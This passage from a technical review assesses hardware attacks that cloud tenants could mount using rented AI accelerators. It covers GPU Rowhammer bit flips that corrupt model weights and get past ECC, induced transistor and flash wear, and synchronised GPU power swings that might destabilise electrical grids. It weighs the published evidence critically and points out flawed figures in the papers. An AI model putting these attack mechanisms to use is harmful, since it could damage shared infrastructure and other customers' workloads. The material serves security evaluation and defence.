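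Heidary and Joardar's own attack needs no unusual workload, but a tenant could not carry it out. A dishonest chip factory or design supplier would swap some input wires inside the multipliers before manufacture, so that normal use aged certain transistors faster. In simulation, image-recognition networks lost 51% of their accuracy on average after four years, and transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, lost 14%. This suggests that ageing in AI hardware could seriously harm results, but it gives little evidence about whether a customer could cause that ageing.

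Chips can also carry sensors that warn when a signal arrives close to the clock tick. Designers usually fit them only to the slowest paths, leaving other paths unmonitored. Mashburn and colleagues suggest feeding idle circuits harmless inputs that let stressed transistors recover. They also suggest counting suspicious instruction patterns, though they expect a skilled programmer to evade these counters.

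### How repeated access flips bits in memory

Ageing physically changes a chip, even if the only symptom is wrong data, so an operator has to slow the chip down or replace it. Memory can produce wrong data without any such change. Each cell in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores a bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second.

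Reading a memory cell opens its whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program opens the same rows often enough between refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, doesn't damage the cell, and writing the correct data back fixes the error.

Memory has become easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in one generation of computer memory to 10,000 in the next. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. Researchers have still found ways past these circuits in several generations of computer memory, and in 2025 they did so on a GPU.

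### The GPU tests of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. The card uses GDDR6 graphics memory. They switched off its error correction and found eight flipped bits across the four memory banks they tested. The weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row.

Only eight bits flipped in the 48 GB card, but a single flip can ruin an AI model. The models in the test stored each weight (a number learned in training) in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

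These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the victim's data in a different place each time. The test also assumed that two customers took turns on one GPU and had data in the same memory bank. A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share it with anyone. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a card between users, also keeps their data in separate parts of memory.

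In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more bit flips. They tested one card of each model, and the four vulnerable cards were all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and used GDDR6 memory. The flip rates below come from four memory banks per card with error correction off.

| GPU | Result in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | about 378,000 flips per GB |
| RTX A6000 | about 114,000 flips per GB |
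| RTX A4500 | about 75,000 flips per GB |
| RTX A4000 | about 73,000 flips per GB |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, RTX 3080 Mobile and several newer workstation cards | no flips |
| A30, with high-bandwidth memory | no flips |

For comparison, the 2025 study found the equivalent of 16 bit flips per GB on the A6000. The difference is due to a better method, so a card with no flips today may show some once researchers improve the method again. The 2025 study found no bit flips on an A100, a datacentre GPU with high-bandwidth memory. The large GPUs used for AI training have this type of memory, and neither study shows that a tenant can corrupt it.

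### How far error correction holds

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits beside the data. On these workstation cards, the tests indicate one check byte for every 16 bytes. The code can correct one flipped bit in such a block, and it can detect two but not correct them. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the card "corrects" the wrong bit and reports nothing unusual.

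After the 2025 findings, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The advice was sound at the time because ECC can correct isolated flips. However, Lin and colleagues measured a 3–10% slowdown in machine-learning jobs on the A6000 with ECC on, and the check bits take up about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

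The 2026 attack flips so many bits that some fall in the same block. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, mostly on the A5000. They then repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the provider of their three rented cards did not let them turn ECC on. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect.

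On these cards, each detected error stops every job and forces a reset. The errors came about once an hour, and repairs in a cloud take 0.3 hours, according to earlier work. If the attack resumed after every repair, the machine would be out of service for 0.3 of every 1.32 hours, or about 23% of the time. This assumes that the operator gives the machine back to the same customer after every crash.

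Lin and colleagues also used such errors on the A6000 to gain full control of the host computer. That matters most where several customers' programs share one operating system. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers showed it only on the A6000.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient by itself. A driver update alone will not fix the problem either. NVIDIA also advises operators to turn on the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of the host's memory that a GPU can reach. It recommends using datacentre cards for sensitive uses and monitoring memory errors and unexpected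 resets.

The tests partly support the IOMMU advice. When the researchers used detected errors, they took over the host only with the IOMMU off, but with the one undetected error they succeeded even with it on. NVIDIA's claim that isolation can "block or substantially limit" the takeover therefore seems fair, as long as readers don't take it to mean that isolation always blocks the takeover.

Newer hardware offers more protection. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside their memory chips turn it on automatically. Lin and colleagues expect three flips in one block to defeat that too, though they have not shown it on those cards. They favor stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row opens.

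### When repairs use up a card's spare parts

GPUs also take faulty memory out of use. On cards older than Ampere, the driver stops using any page (a small region of memory) that suffers an uncorrectable error, according to NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement*. For newer generations, NVIDIA also lists error containment, which tries to stop only the affected program. The card then sets the faulty page aside and keeps working. At the next reset, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare and can use the page again, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*.

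This system treats any row with an uncorrectable error as bad, but Rowhammer causes such errors in rows that would otherwise work well. Each bank in the tested cards has eight spare rows, and every detected error uses one up. On the A6000 with ECC on, the 2026 tests by Lin and colleagues caused a ninth error in one bank within 18 hours. The card then flagged itself as defective, which made it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy.

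The memory cells were probably no worse than before, so calling this physical damage would be misleading. But the bank had no spare rows left, so the card could not replace a row there that later failed from ordinary causes. The owner may have to take the card out of service, so the cost could be similar to that of real wear. Error containment would protect other customers' jobs but would not restore the spare rows.

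An operator has a good chance of noticing this kind of attack, because memory errors and row replacements are normally rare. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable above a few thousand, so a sudden rise is a better sign of an attack than a high total.

### Writing to flash drives

Flash storage wears out through normal use. A flash cell stores data as charge behind a thin insulating layer. Every time the drive erases and rewrites the cell, it pushes charge through that layer and damages it slightly. After enough cycles, the cell can no longer hold data reliably. Reading causes much less wear than writing.

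Drives spread this damage by wear levelling. The controller moves data so that no block of cells goes through many more cycles than the others, and it replaces worn blocks from a reserve. A program that rewrites one small file all day therefore wears the whole drive a little instead of quickly ruining one spot. But wear levelling does not reduce total wear, and moving the data adds some writes.

Manufacturers state how much data a customer can write to a drive during its warranty. A 4 TB drive rated for one full write a day over five years has an allowance of 4 × 365 × 5 = 7,300 TB. A tenant writing 1 GB a second without stopping would write 86.4 TB a day and use up the allowance in 12 weeks. If the tenant were limited to 100 MB a second, this would take more than two years. A drive can outlast its rating, so it may keep working after the allowance runs out.

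The next customer to use the same drive would get one that is already worn, but flash wear is easier to manage than processor ageing. Drives report how much of their rated life remains, and the provider can measure how much each customer writes. It can then limit the write rate, charge for heavy use or move the customer to a drive built for more writing. Storing each customer's data across many drives also distributes the wear.

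### Heating and cooling a GPU

Temperature changes strain a GPU because its materials expand by different amounts. The silicon chip, the board beneath it and the solder between them pull against one another each time the chip warms or cools, and the solder can crack after many cycles.

Engineers often estimate damage from temperature swings with the Coffin–Manson relation, in which the number of cycles to failure is proportional to 1/ΔTᵐ, where ΔT is the size of the swing. For solder, the exponent m is often around 2. With m = 2, a swing of 50 °C does 25 times as much damage as one of 10 °C. Small swings happen far more often, but the relation can exaggerate their effect, because metal springs back from a small enough strain without lasting harm.

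A chip and its cooler take time to warm up, so rapid changes in power produce smaller temperature swings than slow ones. Starting and stopping long jobs produces larger swings, but honest customers do that every day. To show that a tenant can shorten a GPU's life through temperature swings, an experiment would have to cycle a group of cards until some failed and compare them with cards that ran at a steady temperature.

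Thermal throttling limits only part of this strain. A chip that stays below the throttling temperature can still warm and cool repeatedly, and its transistors keep ageing. Better cooling helps with both because it lowers the chip's temperature at full load and narrows the gap between its busy and idle temperatures.

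## Bench measurements and simulation of fast GPU power swings

A power swing that lasts a thousandth of a second barely changes a chip's temperature, but the electricity supply still has to follow it. In July 2026, Ji, Pan and Xu of Zhejiang University described an attack called Bit2Watt, in which a tenant makes the power draw of many rented GPUs rise and fall thousands of times a second. They argue that these swings could distort the local supply, make it unstable and eventually shut down the datacentre's servers.

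Their evidence comes from tests of very different sizes.

| Test | Size | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs | Six models | Measured |
| GPU room | About 100 GPUs | Measured, but without the attack |
| Solar inverter | One development kit | Measured |
| Testbed | About 8 kW, including six GPUs | Measured |
| Local grid | 1 MW, including 1,000 GPUs | Simulated |
| Transmission grids | 118 and 9,241 nodes | Simulated |

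In the GPU room, the researchers changed the supply voltage and recorded how the load responded, but they did not run the attack. The largest group of real GPUs that ran it was the six in the testbed.

### Why a GPU's power follows its work

A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches. A chip's power is therefore roughly proportional to a × C × V² × f, where a is the share of transistors that switch on each clock tick, C their capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. The value of a stays high during a large calculation and falls while the chip waits for data. The change takes a few clock ticks, each shorter than a billionth of a second. Regulators beside the chip hold V nearly constant, so the current rises and falls with the work. According to Mughees and colleagues, such changes can take less than a millisecond and spread outward from the chip through the server's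 power supply.

Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, used an oscilloscope to measure the current to an RTX 4090 in a workstation during training of a small language model. When training paused to save a copy of the model, the current dropped from near its peak to almost its idle level within milliseconds.

Ji and colleagues measured much faster swings on the 12-volt lines that feed the GPU. Across six NVIDIA models, the swings ranged from 103 to 355 W and repeated between 1,200 and 6,000 times a second. This is solid evidence that a tenant's program can change a GPU's power draw that quickly. However, the newest model was from 2022, and only the V100 and A100 were datacentre cards.

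The researchers tested a purpose-built program and a version hidden in ordinary model training. The training version produced larger power swings on every GPU, but the researchers could not control its rhythm precisely. This weakens the case for an attack that is both powerful and hard to spot, because the swings from many GPUs add up to one large swing only if they keep the same rhythm.

### How to measure distortion and damping

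The mains supply alternates 50 or 60 times a second, ideally as a smooth sine wave. Any other repeating shape is the sum of a sine wave at the mains frequency, called the fundamental, and smaller ones at multiples of it, called harmonics. Total harmonic distortion (THD) compares the two:

THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) / I₁

I₁ is the fundamental current, and I₂, I₃ and so on are the harmonics. If the fundamental is 100 A and the harmonics combine to 46.8 A, the THD is 46.8%. But the harmonics raise the total current by only about 10%, to √(100² + 46.8²) or about 110 A, because the squares of the currents add.

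Limits depend on the standard and where engineers measure. Li and Li cite 5% where a site connects to the public grid, while Ji and colleagues use a 13% guideline for equipment on low-voltage supplies.

The damping ratio describes how fast an oscillation dies away after a disturbance. Engineers write it as ζ, and the size of each swing relative to the one before is

e^(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of 0.46, each swing is about 4% as large as the last, so the disturbance disappears almost at once. At a ratio of zero, the swings stay the same size. At −0.27, each swing is nearly six times as large as the last, and the swings grow until equipment reaches a limit or protection disconnects it.

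### Loads that hold their power constant

A server's power supply draws more current when its input voltage falls, because it has to deliver the same power to the chips and the current is I = P/V. Engineers call this kind of load a constant-power load. A simple electric heater, by contrast, draws less current when the voltage falls.

Ji and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in the room of about 100 GPUs. In ten trials, they switched the supply between about 225 V and 195 V. A heater would draw a quarter less power at the lower voltage, but the room's power stayed within about 1.5% of its normal level on average, so the current must have risen by roughly 15%.

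For small changes in voltage, such a load has a negative resistance of −V²/P. When the voltage dips, the load draws more current, which increases the voltage drop along the line and lowers the load's voltage further. A grid and its loads have natural frequencies at which energy moves back and forth between them. Ordinary resistance damps these oscillations by turning some of their energy into heat, but negative resistance adds energy to them.

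Maharjan and colleagues state in a 2026 study of datacentre loads that an oscillation at a natural frequency dies away only if the grid's resistance and the load's resistance add up to more than zero. They point to Texas in 2009, where wind turbine controls interacted with a transmission line and produced growing oscillations. That event shows the mechanism is real, although it was caused by wind turbines rather than datacentres.

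Inverter-based sources can make the problem worse. A spinning generator stores energy in its heavy rotor, which briefly steadies the grid after a disturbance. A solar inverter stores almost no energy, so its response depends on its control software and filters, which can amplify some frequencies. Ji and colleagues measured this amplification in a small inverter development kit. They also calculated that the system's phase margin falls from about 60° to about 10° as inverters supply more of the power. The phase margin is how much further a control loop's response can lag before the loop starts to oscillate by itself.

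It is less clear that negative resistance can amplify swings as fast as Bit2Watt's. A load can hold its power constant only when changes are slow enough for its controls to follow. *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (Maharjan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four computer models of datacentres, each built by a different group. With the UPS bypassed, no model showed negative resistance at any frequency scanned. With the UPS in double conversion, where all the power changes from alternating to direct current and back, three models showed negative resistance, but none did above about 190 Hz. Bit2Watt's swings are at least six times as fast.

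The room test does not close this gap because it compared average voltages and currents, which are calculated over at least one mains cycle, or 20 milliseconds. It showed that the load holds its power constant over that time or longer, but not whether it does so within a millisecond.

Fast swings could still reduce damping indirectly by pushing the UPS or inverters into a different operating state, as Ji and colleagues suggest. Maharjan and colleagues used only models and did not look for this effect.

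The two studies also differ on which facility is most at risk. Maharjan and colleagues found the largest negative resistance at light load, because V²/P grows as P falls. Ji and colleagues compared the grid's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) with the load's. A heavier load has a lower impedance, which leaves less margin by their test. An operator would have to analyse the building and its grid connection together to know which result applies.

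### The simulated 1 MW grid

The most severe effects appeared in a simulated local grid with a total load of 1 MW. GPUs made up about a quarter of the load, and the rest was background demand such as household appliances. With 1,000 GPUs swinging together and inverters supplying 90% of the power, the current's total harmonic distortion (THD) reached 46.8%. The damping ratio fell from 0.46 with 200 GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000.

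When inverters supplied only 10%, the THD was still 19.6%, so a large part of the distortion did not depend on having many inverters. Slow swings like those of an air conditioner had almost no effect in the same model.

A THD of 46.8% adds only about 10% to the current, so The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) is wrong to describe the simulated grid as wasting nearly half its current. The article correctly stresses that the result depends on worst-case assumptions and that the researchers attacked no live system.

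The main assumption is that all 1,000 GPUs swing at the same frequency and peak at the same instant. At 200 W each, the total swing is 200 kW, compared with about 6 kW if their timing were random. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly aligning all the GPUs remains a challenge.

They nevertheless call their results a "conservative bound". Engineers who design protection use that phrase to mean a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which this is. But the simulated attack is perfectly synchronized, which makes it stronger than a real one, so the results are not a cautious estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

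In a separate calculation, the researchers gave each GPU a random timing error. They report that errors with a typical size of a fifth of a cycle reduce the attack's amplitude by about 20%. That figure seems to describe only the height of the peak. With such errors, about 79% of the GPUs are at high power at the peak, and about 21% are still at high power half a cycle later. The swing between those two moments is therefore 58% of its full size, a reduction of 42%.

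### Problems with the published settings

The paper gives the power of the simulated GPUs as

P(t) = 50 + 200 sin(2πft) kW

The power given by this formula ranges from −150 kW to 250 kW and is below zero for about 42% of each cycle. A GPU can't send power back to the grid, so the formula can't describe real GPUs.

The most likely explanation is a misprint. A load of 150 + 100 sin(2πft) kW would range from 50 to 250 kW. Its peak would match the quarter of 1 MW that the paper assigns to the GPUs, and its swing would be 200 W per card, close to the 204 W that the researchers measured on their reference card, the RTX 3090. If the simulation did use the printed formula, the swing was 400 kW, twice what 1,000 such cards could produce.

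The next step has a similar problem, because it limits the current drawn to 10 A, which would allow only 5 kW at the model's 500 V. The printed equations must therefore leave out some scaling or contain another error. Without the simulation file, nobody can tell which load produced the 46.8%.

The grid connection also looks implausible. The settings list a 400 V source and a 5 km line with an inductance of 0.93 millihenries. Even if that inductance is for the whole line and not for each kilometre, the line's reactance at 50 Hz is about 0.29 ohms, which limits the power it could carry to 400²/0.29, or about 550 kW. With inverters supplying 10% of a 1 MW load, the line would have to carry 900 kW.

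The settings may omit a transformer that raises the voltage. Otherwise, the simulated connection was much weaker than engineers would build for this load, and a weak connection makes distortion and instability worse.

These problems don't rule out the mechanism, but they make the exact percentages unreliable. A thousand GPUs were a quarter of this small grid's load. A quarter of the load at a site like Meta's 150 MW cluster would be more than 37 MW, so an attacker there would have to control tens of thousands of modern GPUs and synchronize them to within a fraction of a millisecond.

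### What the 8 kW testbed showed

The hardware testbed comes closest to testing the whole chain. A grid simulator supplied 220 V, and an inverter fed by a solar emulator provided about 40% of the power. Three workstations held the six GPUs, and the testbed also included a battery and ordinary loads such as water heaters and light bulbs. The GPUs' power passed through a UPS, a PDU and the workstations' power supplies, so the researchers could measure the current at each stage.

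The power supplies removed most of the fast power fluctuations. THD even fell at the power supplies and the PDU during the attack, partly because the attack also increased the fundamental current, I₁. THD is the ratio of harmonic current to I₁, so a larger I₁ lowers it even when the harmonics stay the same.

The UPS reduced the fastest components further but strengthened some at a few hundred hertz. The third and fifth harmonics of the current it drew, at 150 and 250 Hz, rose sharply. The voltage ripple on its internal direct-current link rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the limit the researchers took from a manufacturer's specification.

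Ji and colleagues attribute this to the UPS's controls, which normally adjust its input current smoothly to match the power its load needs. Fast swings disturbed that balance and pushed the UPS into current limiting, a protective mode that cuts off the peaks of the current. The energy of the fast swings then reappeared as slower variations on the direct-current link, which distorted the grid-side current.

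This is the study's most useful physical result because it shows that a filter can change a disturbance as well as weaken it. But the attack also raised the current at every stage, and in a UPS fed from a single-phase supply, ripple normally grows with load even when the load is steady. To isolate the effect of the swings, the researchers would have to compare the attack with a steady job that draws the same average power. The result may also depend on how heavily they loaded the UPS, because a UPS close to its rated power reaches its current limit sooner.

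The testbed results are about distortion. The negative damping ratio comes only from the simulation, where inverters supplied more than twice the share of power that they did in the testbed.

### Whether fast swings leave the building

In November 2026, Alexakis and colleagues objected that a facility's power electronics largely absorb kilohertz-range power swings, so the swings have little effect beyond the local system. A simple energy calculation supports their objection.

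Li and Li measured how one computer's power supply responded when the GPU's power draw jumped by about 180 W. The current from the wall socket stayed near its old level for 20 to 50 milliseconds while capacitors in the power supply covered the difference. Supplying an extra 180 W for 50 milliseconds takes about 9 joules (180 × 0.05), which is within the 5 to 15 joules that the researchers estimate such supplies store.

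Suppose a GPU's power swings between 100 W above and 100 W below its average. If the swing repeats 1,000 times a second, each half lasts 0.0005 seconds, and the capacitors have to supply or absorb only 0.05 joules in that time. If it repeats once a second, they would have to supply or absorb 50 joules, which is more than they hold. The power supply can therefore smooth out the fast swing but not the slow one.

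Li and Li warn that many GPUs changing power draw at once might need more energy than the power supplies store. This concern is valid for slow or lasting changes. For fast swings, adding GPUs makes little difference because each group has its own power supplies and capacitors.

Alexakis and colleagues also publish a model of the power supplies and UPS. With their settings, a 200 kW swing at 1,000 Hz shrinks to about 140 W (0.07%) by the time it reaches the grid. Without the UPS, the power supplies would let through about 10 kW (5%).

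In their own test of a GPU, the power drawn from the workstation's supply stopped following the commanded pattern above about 5 Hz, whereas Ji and colleagues recorded swings hundreds of times faster. The two teams used different cards, programs and measuring equipment, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A job that resembles ordinary training may not be able to change its power draw as quickly as a purpose-built program can.

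The testbed supports the objection in one respect, because the power supplies, the first stage outside the GPU, absorbed most of the fast variation in power. But it also weakens the objection, because the model used by Alexakis and colleagues is linear, so it can shrink or enlarge each frequency but can't turn one frequency into another. A UPS in current limiting can do that, so a linear model would miss the slower distortion that appeared in the testbed.

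The effect of a UPS also depends on its operating mode. According to Maharjan and colleagues, many UPSs spend most of their time in a bypass mode and switch to double conversion during voltage disturbances, though some at AI training sites have no bypass. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models the bypass as a direct connection between the computing load and the grid. In bypass, the UPS would provide no filtering, but its converters also couldn't create the slower distortion.

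Alexakis and colleagues are probably right that little of the original fast swing leaves a large facility, but it is still unclear whether harmful distortion does. Large sites have many UPSs and transformers between the GPUs and the grid, and the harmonics from different units can partly cancel. Measurements on both sides of a full-sized UPS, first with fast swings and then with a steady load of the same average power, would help settle the question.

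Grid studies usually cover slower changes in power. The load in *Stability Enhancement of Centralized UPS Data Center Systems Under Weak-Grid Conditions* (2026), for example, varies mainly below 5 Hz. Such studies can't confirm or rule out problems at a few hundred hertz.

### From a local disturbance to a continental blackout

Ji and colleagues then extended the simulation to transmission grids. In a standard test network of 118 nodes, the attack split the generators into two groups running at different frequencies. In a real grid, this would make protective equipment disconnect lines. Adding damping steadied the frequency more than adding inertia (the stored energy of spinning machines) did.

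In a simulation using a modified model of the European grid with 9,241 nodes, a local disturbance set off 13 stages of failures that disconnected 1,238 lines and cut off about 81% of the load.

The disturbance that started this cascade was 2% of the whole system's load. In a grid carrying 300 GW, roughly Europe's load, that would be 6 GW. At 200 W per GPU, a tenant would need 30 million GPUs swinging together to cause it. Nothing in the 1 MW simulation suggests a disturbance of that size, and the filtering in the testbed makes one even less likely.

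The cascade model therefore shows what might happen after a very large local failure, but it does not show that rented GPUs could cause one. Its results also changed sharply with small changes in the starting conditions. Ji and colleagues point out that this would make it hard for an attacker with limited knowledge of the grid to plan the outcome.

### Heating and tripped protection

Ji and colleagues use the name Watt2Bit for the reverse effect, in which a disturbed power supply harms the computers that disturbed it. A current I heats a wire or transformer of resistance R in proportion to I²R. Harmonics increase this heating by adding to the total current. The resistance to them is also higher, because rapidly alternating current flows mostly near the surface of a conductor and so uses less of it.

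The researchers calculated from the attack's harmonics that heating would rise by about 17.8%. A part that normally runs 50 °C above its surroundings would get roughly 9 °C hotter. Over months or years, the extra heat could shorten the life of the part's insulation, but a few minutes would make little difference unless the part was already close to its limit. The researchers did not test this by running equipment until it overheated or aged.

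Their claim about protection also comes from a formula. A common type of relay, which tells a breaker to open, trips after

t = k × 0.14 / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1) seconds

Iₛ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and k is a setting the engineer chooses. Ji and colleagues write that doubling the current trips the relay in about two seconds. At twice Iₛ, the formula gives a trip time of 10 × k seconds, so a two-second trip requires a k of 0.2. With k set to 1, the relay would take ten seconds.

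Distortion alone is unlikely to double the current. With the fundamental unchanged, the THD would have to reach 173%, far above even the simulated 46.8%. The more realistic risk is on a circuit already carrying about 95% of Iₛ. Distortion of 46.8% would raise that current to about 105% of Iₛ, and with k at 0.2 the relay would trip after about half a minute. However, many digital relays filter out harmonics and would not respond to this increase.

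## Grid models of slow, synchronised power swings

The capacitors in servers' power supplies can absorb power swings that repeat a thousand times a second, but not swings of the same size that repeat once a second. With the power supply and UPS settings that Alexakis and colleagues publish, a once-a-second swing is about 1% larger at the grid than at the processors.

The UPS does little to stop slow power swings. In double-conversion mode, its controls hold the voltage of an internal direct-current link steady, so the power drawn from the grid follows the servers' demand within a few hundredths of a second. The battery could smooth a slow swing, but it normally supplies power only when the mains fails. In bypass mode, the UPS does no smoothing. Slow swings therefore reach the generators almost unchanged, unless the operator has added storage or software to smooth them.

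### How a load can drive a forced oscillation

When demand rises, the rotors of all the spinning generators on the grid give up some of their energy and slow down slightly, until the turbines receive more steam, gas or water. The grid's frequency falls with them. In the first moments,

rate of change of frequency = −ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the extra demand, f₀ the normal frequency and S the combined rating of the generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply that rating from their stored energy alone. On a 60 Hz grid with a rating of 30 GW and an H of 4 seconds, an extra 100 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.025 Hz per second. If the extra demand ends after half a second, the frequency has fallen by only about 0.01 Hz.

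Repetition can make the movement much larger. Transmission lines link generators somewhat as springs link weights, so groups of generators at opposite ends of a large grid can swing against each other. Mughees and colleagues put the rate of these natural swings at 0.1 to 1 per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) points out that training steps lasting one to ten seconds repeat at rates in the same range. GPUs also exchange data many times within a step, but those exchanges take milliseconds, which is too fast to match the swings.

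When a load rises and falls at close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, each push comes as the generators are already moving in that direction. The swing grows until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the load adds. For a simple oscillator, the final swing is about 1/(2ζ) times the movement that a steady push of the same size would cause, where ζ is the damping ratio. A damping ratio of 5% multiplies the movement by ten, and one of 25% doubles it.

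Engineers call this a forced oscillation. It lasts as long as something drives it and then dies away, whereas an oscillation with negative damping grows by itself. Most past cases came from faulty generating equipment. NERC's *January 11 2019 Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) describes one in which a faulty input to the controls of a single Florida steam turbine caused oscillations for about 18 minutes. Fritch's *EI Oscillation Event* (2019) reports power swings of 50 MW as far away as New England.

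NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, sets out essential actions for the companies that run the grid. According to Mughees and colleagues, the alert names AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations. They add that natural swings generally become less damped as inverter-based sources replace spinning generators.

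### How the swings of many jobs add up

The √N rule for independent processors also applies to whole jobs, such as 100 equal ones that repeat at the same rate. Each job's swing can be drawn as an arrow, whose length is the size of the swing and whose direction is the point the job has reached in its cycle. If all the jobs are in step, the arrows point the same way and the total is 100 times one job's swing. If their timing is random, most of the arrows cancel. The square of the total's length is

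N + the sum of 2 × cos(difference in direction) over every pair of jobs

With random timing, the cosines average out to zero, so the squared total averages N. The typical total is therefore √N, or 10 for 100 jobs. If each of those 100 jobs swings by half its average power, the total training load swings by 50% when the jobs are in step and by about 5% when their timing is random.

The total for 100 equal jobs is typically 10, and the chance that it exceeds k times that value is about e^(−k²). It therefore passes 20 about 2% of the time and 30 about one time in 8,000. The jobs are very unlikely to come close to full alignment by chance.

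Jobs of different sizes change the result. The typical total is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual swings. If 100 jobs each swing by 1 MW, that gives 10 MW. If three large jobs swing by 40 MW between them and 60 small ones by 1 MW each, it gives

√(3 × 13.3² + 60 × 1²) ≈ 24 MW

The combined swing if everything aligned is still 100 MW, but the site now behaves as if it had only 17 equal jobs.

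Jobs whose power draw swings at different rates also drift in and out of step. Two jobs whose rates differ by 0.2 cycles per second line up every five seconds. Among a hundred varied jobs, some swings always cancel others. Three large jobs line up far more often, and the site's total power draw swings strongly each time. Jobs with exactly the same rate keep whatever cancellation or reinforcement they start with.

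### From one GPU to a modelled facility

Alexakis and colleagues based their facility model on training runs measured on one workstation GPU. In the unoptimised run, successive cycles were almost identical. Power overshot briefly each time the calculation resumed, which the researchers attribute to the workstation's power supply.

In their model, training takes 60% of a facility's average demand. Cooling and other building equipment take a steady 30%, and inference and other jobs whose variations average out take the remaining 10%. This split produced the swings given earlier: 58% of average demand with a single training job, 12% with many unrelated jobs and 29% in the realistic mix with three larger jobs.

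The ratio of 29 to 12 is almost the same as the ratio of 24 to 10 in the simple sum above. The match is partly luck, because the simple sum depends on the number of small jobs. Still, both calculations show that three large jobs can more than double the swing. Alexakis and colleagues chose the realistic mix themselves rather than basing it on a provider's records. A site where the largest customer takes 5% of the power would be much steadier.

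The 58% figure depends heavily on the overshoot. In the model, a job draws 47% less power when idle than when busy. If the two phases last equally long, that produces a swing of only about 37% of the facility's average demand, and the overshoot accounts for the rest. The power supplies in a large hall differ and do not all respond at the same instant, which would probably reduce the overshoot. But Choukse and colleagues report that GPUs in large training jobs can fall almost to idle power, a deeper drop than 47%. The figure is plausible for a site that trains one large model, but it could be too high or too low.

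### The supercomputer test

Alexakis and colleagues also tested whether coordinated computing measurably affects the power supply outside the building. With the institution's permission, they made several nodes of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers alternate between high and low load once a second. They used nodes with ordinary processors because the machine's GPUs were not yet available. The supply voltage in a laboratory about 1 km away, on the same substation, began to rise and fall once a second, by 0.2 V from lowest to highest.

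A 0.2 V oscillation is less than 0.1% of a 230 V supply, so the test caused no meaningful disturbance. The researchers attribute the oscillation's small size to the few nodes they used and to the batteries and flywheels that reportedly support the machine. The oscillation started when the load pattern did and had the same rhythm, which is good evidence that a slow power swing can spread beyond a real facility, even one with energy storage.

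The researchers do not report how many megawatts the nodes' power swung by, so the result can't be scaled up to a larger load. They measured voltage near the site, which responds to local current, and not the motion of generators. They examined whether a larger swing would drive a forced oscillation only in simulations.

### When generator controls reach their limits

Alexakis and colleagues ran their main simulation on a standard test grid with 68 nodes and 16 generators, to which they added a datacentre with an average demand of 420 MW. They first used a linear model, in which doubling the load's swing doubles the generators' response. They then ran a full simulation that included the limits of the generators' controls.

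The two relevant controls are the automatic voltage regulator, which adjusts the magnetic field of a generator's rotor to keep the voltage steady, and the power system stabiliser, which adds a signal to the regulator to damp swings. Each can make only a limited correction. When the datacentre's swing pushed them to their limits, the generators swung more than the linear model predicted. The peak response of the worst-affected generator was about nine times the predicted size.

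The researchers confirmed the cause by relaxing the limits in steps. The swing shrank each time and matched the linear prediction once they had removed the limits. Even with the limits in place, the swing settled at a constant size. But the grid was fragile while it lasted, because a further small disturbance at about the same rate would have died away very slowly, with a damping ratio of about 0.5%.

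This result is important to grid planners because a linear study would have missed most of the effect. But three choices made the simulated effect larger. The researchers placed the datacentre where the grid was especially sensitive. They cut the inertia of the worst-affected generator to 70% of its normal value, which lowered the power swing needed to push its voltage regulator to the limit from about 70 MW to about 10 MW. They also used the load from the single-job facility rather than from the realistic mix of tenants.

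The third choice matters most for judging the risk from a cloud customer. At the density of Meta's 150 MW site, a 420 MW site would hold about 230,000 GPUs. A company training its own model might run most of them as one job, but a tenant would have to rent most of the site to have the same effect. The simulation is therefore better evidence about accidental swings at dedicated training sites than about deliberate ones in shared facilities.

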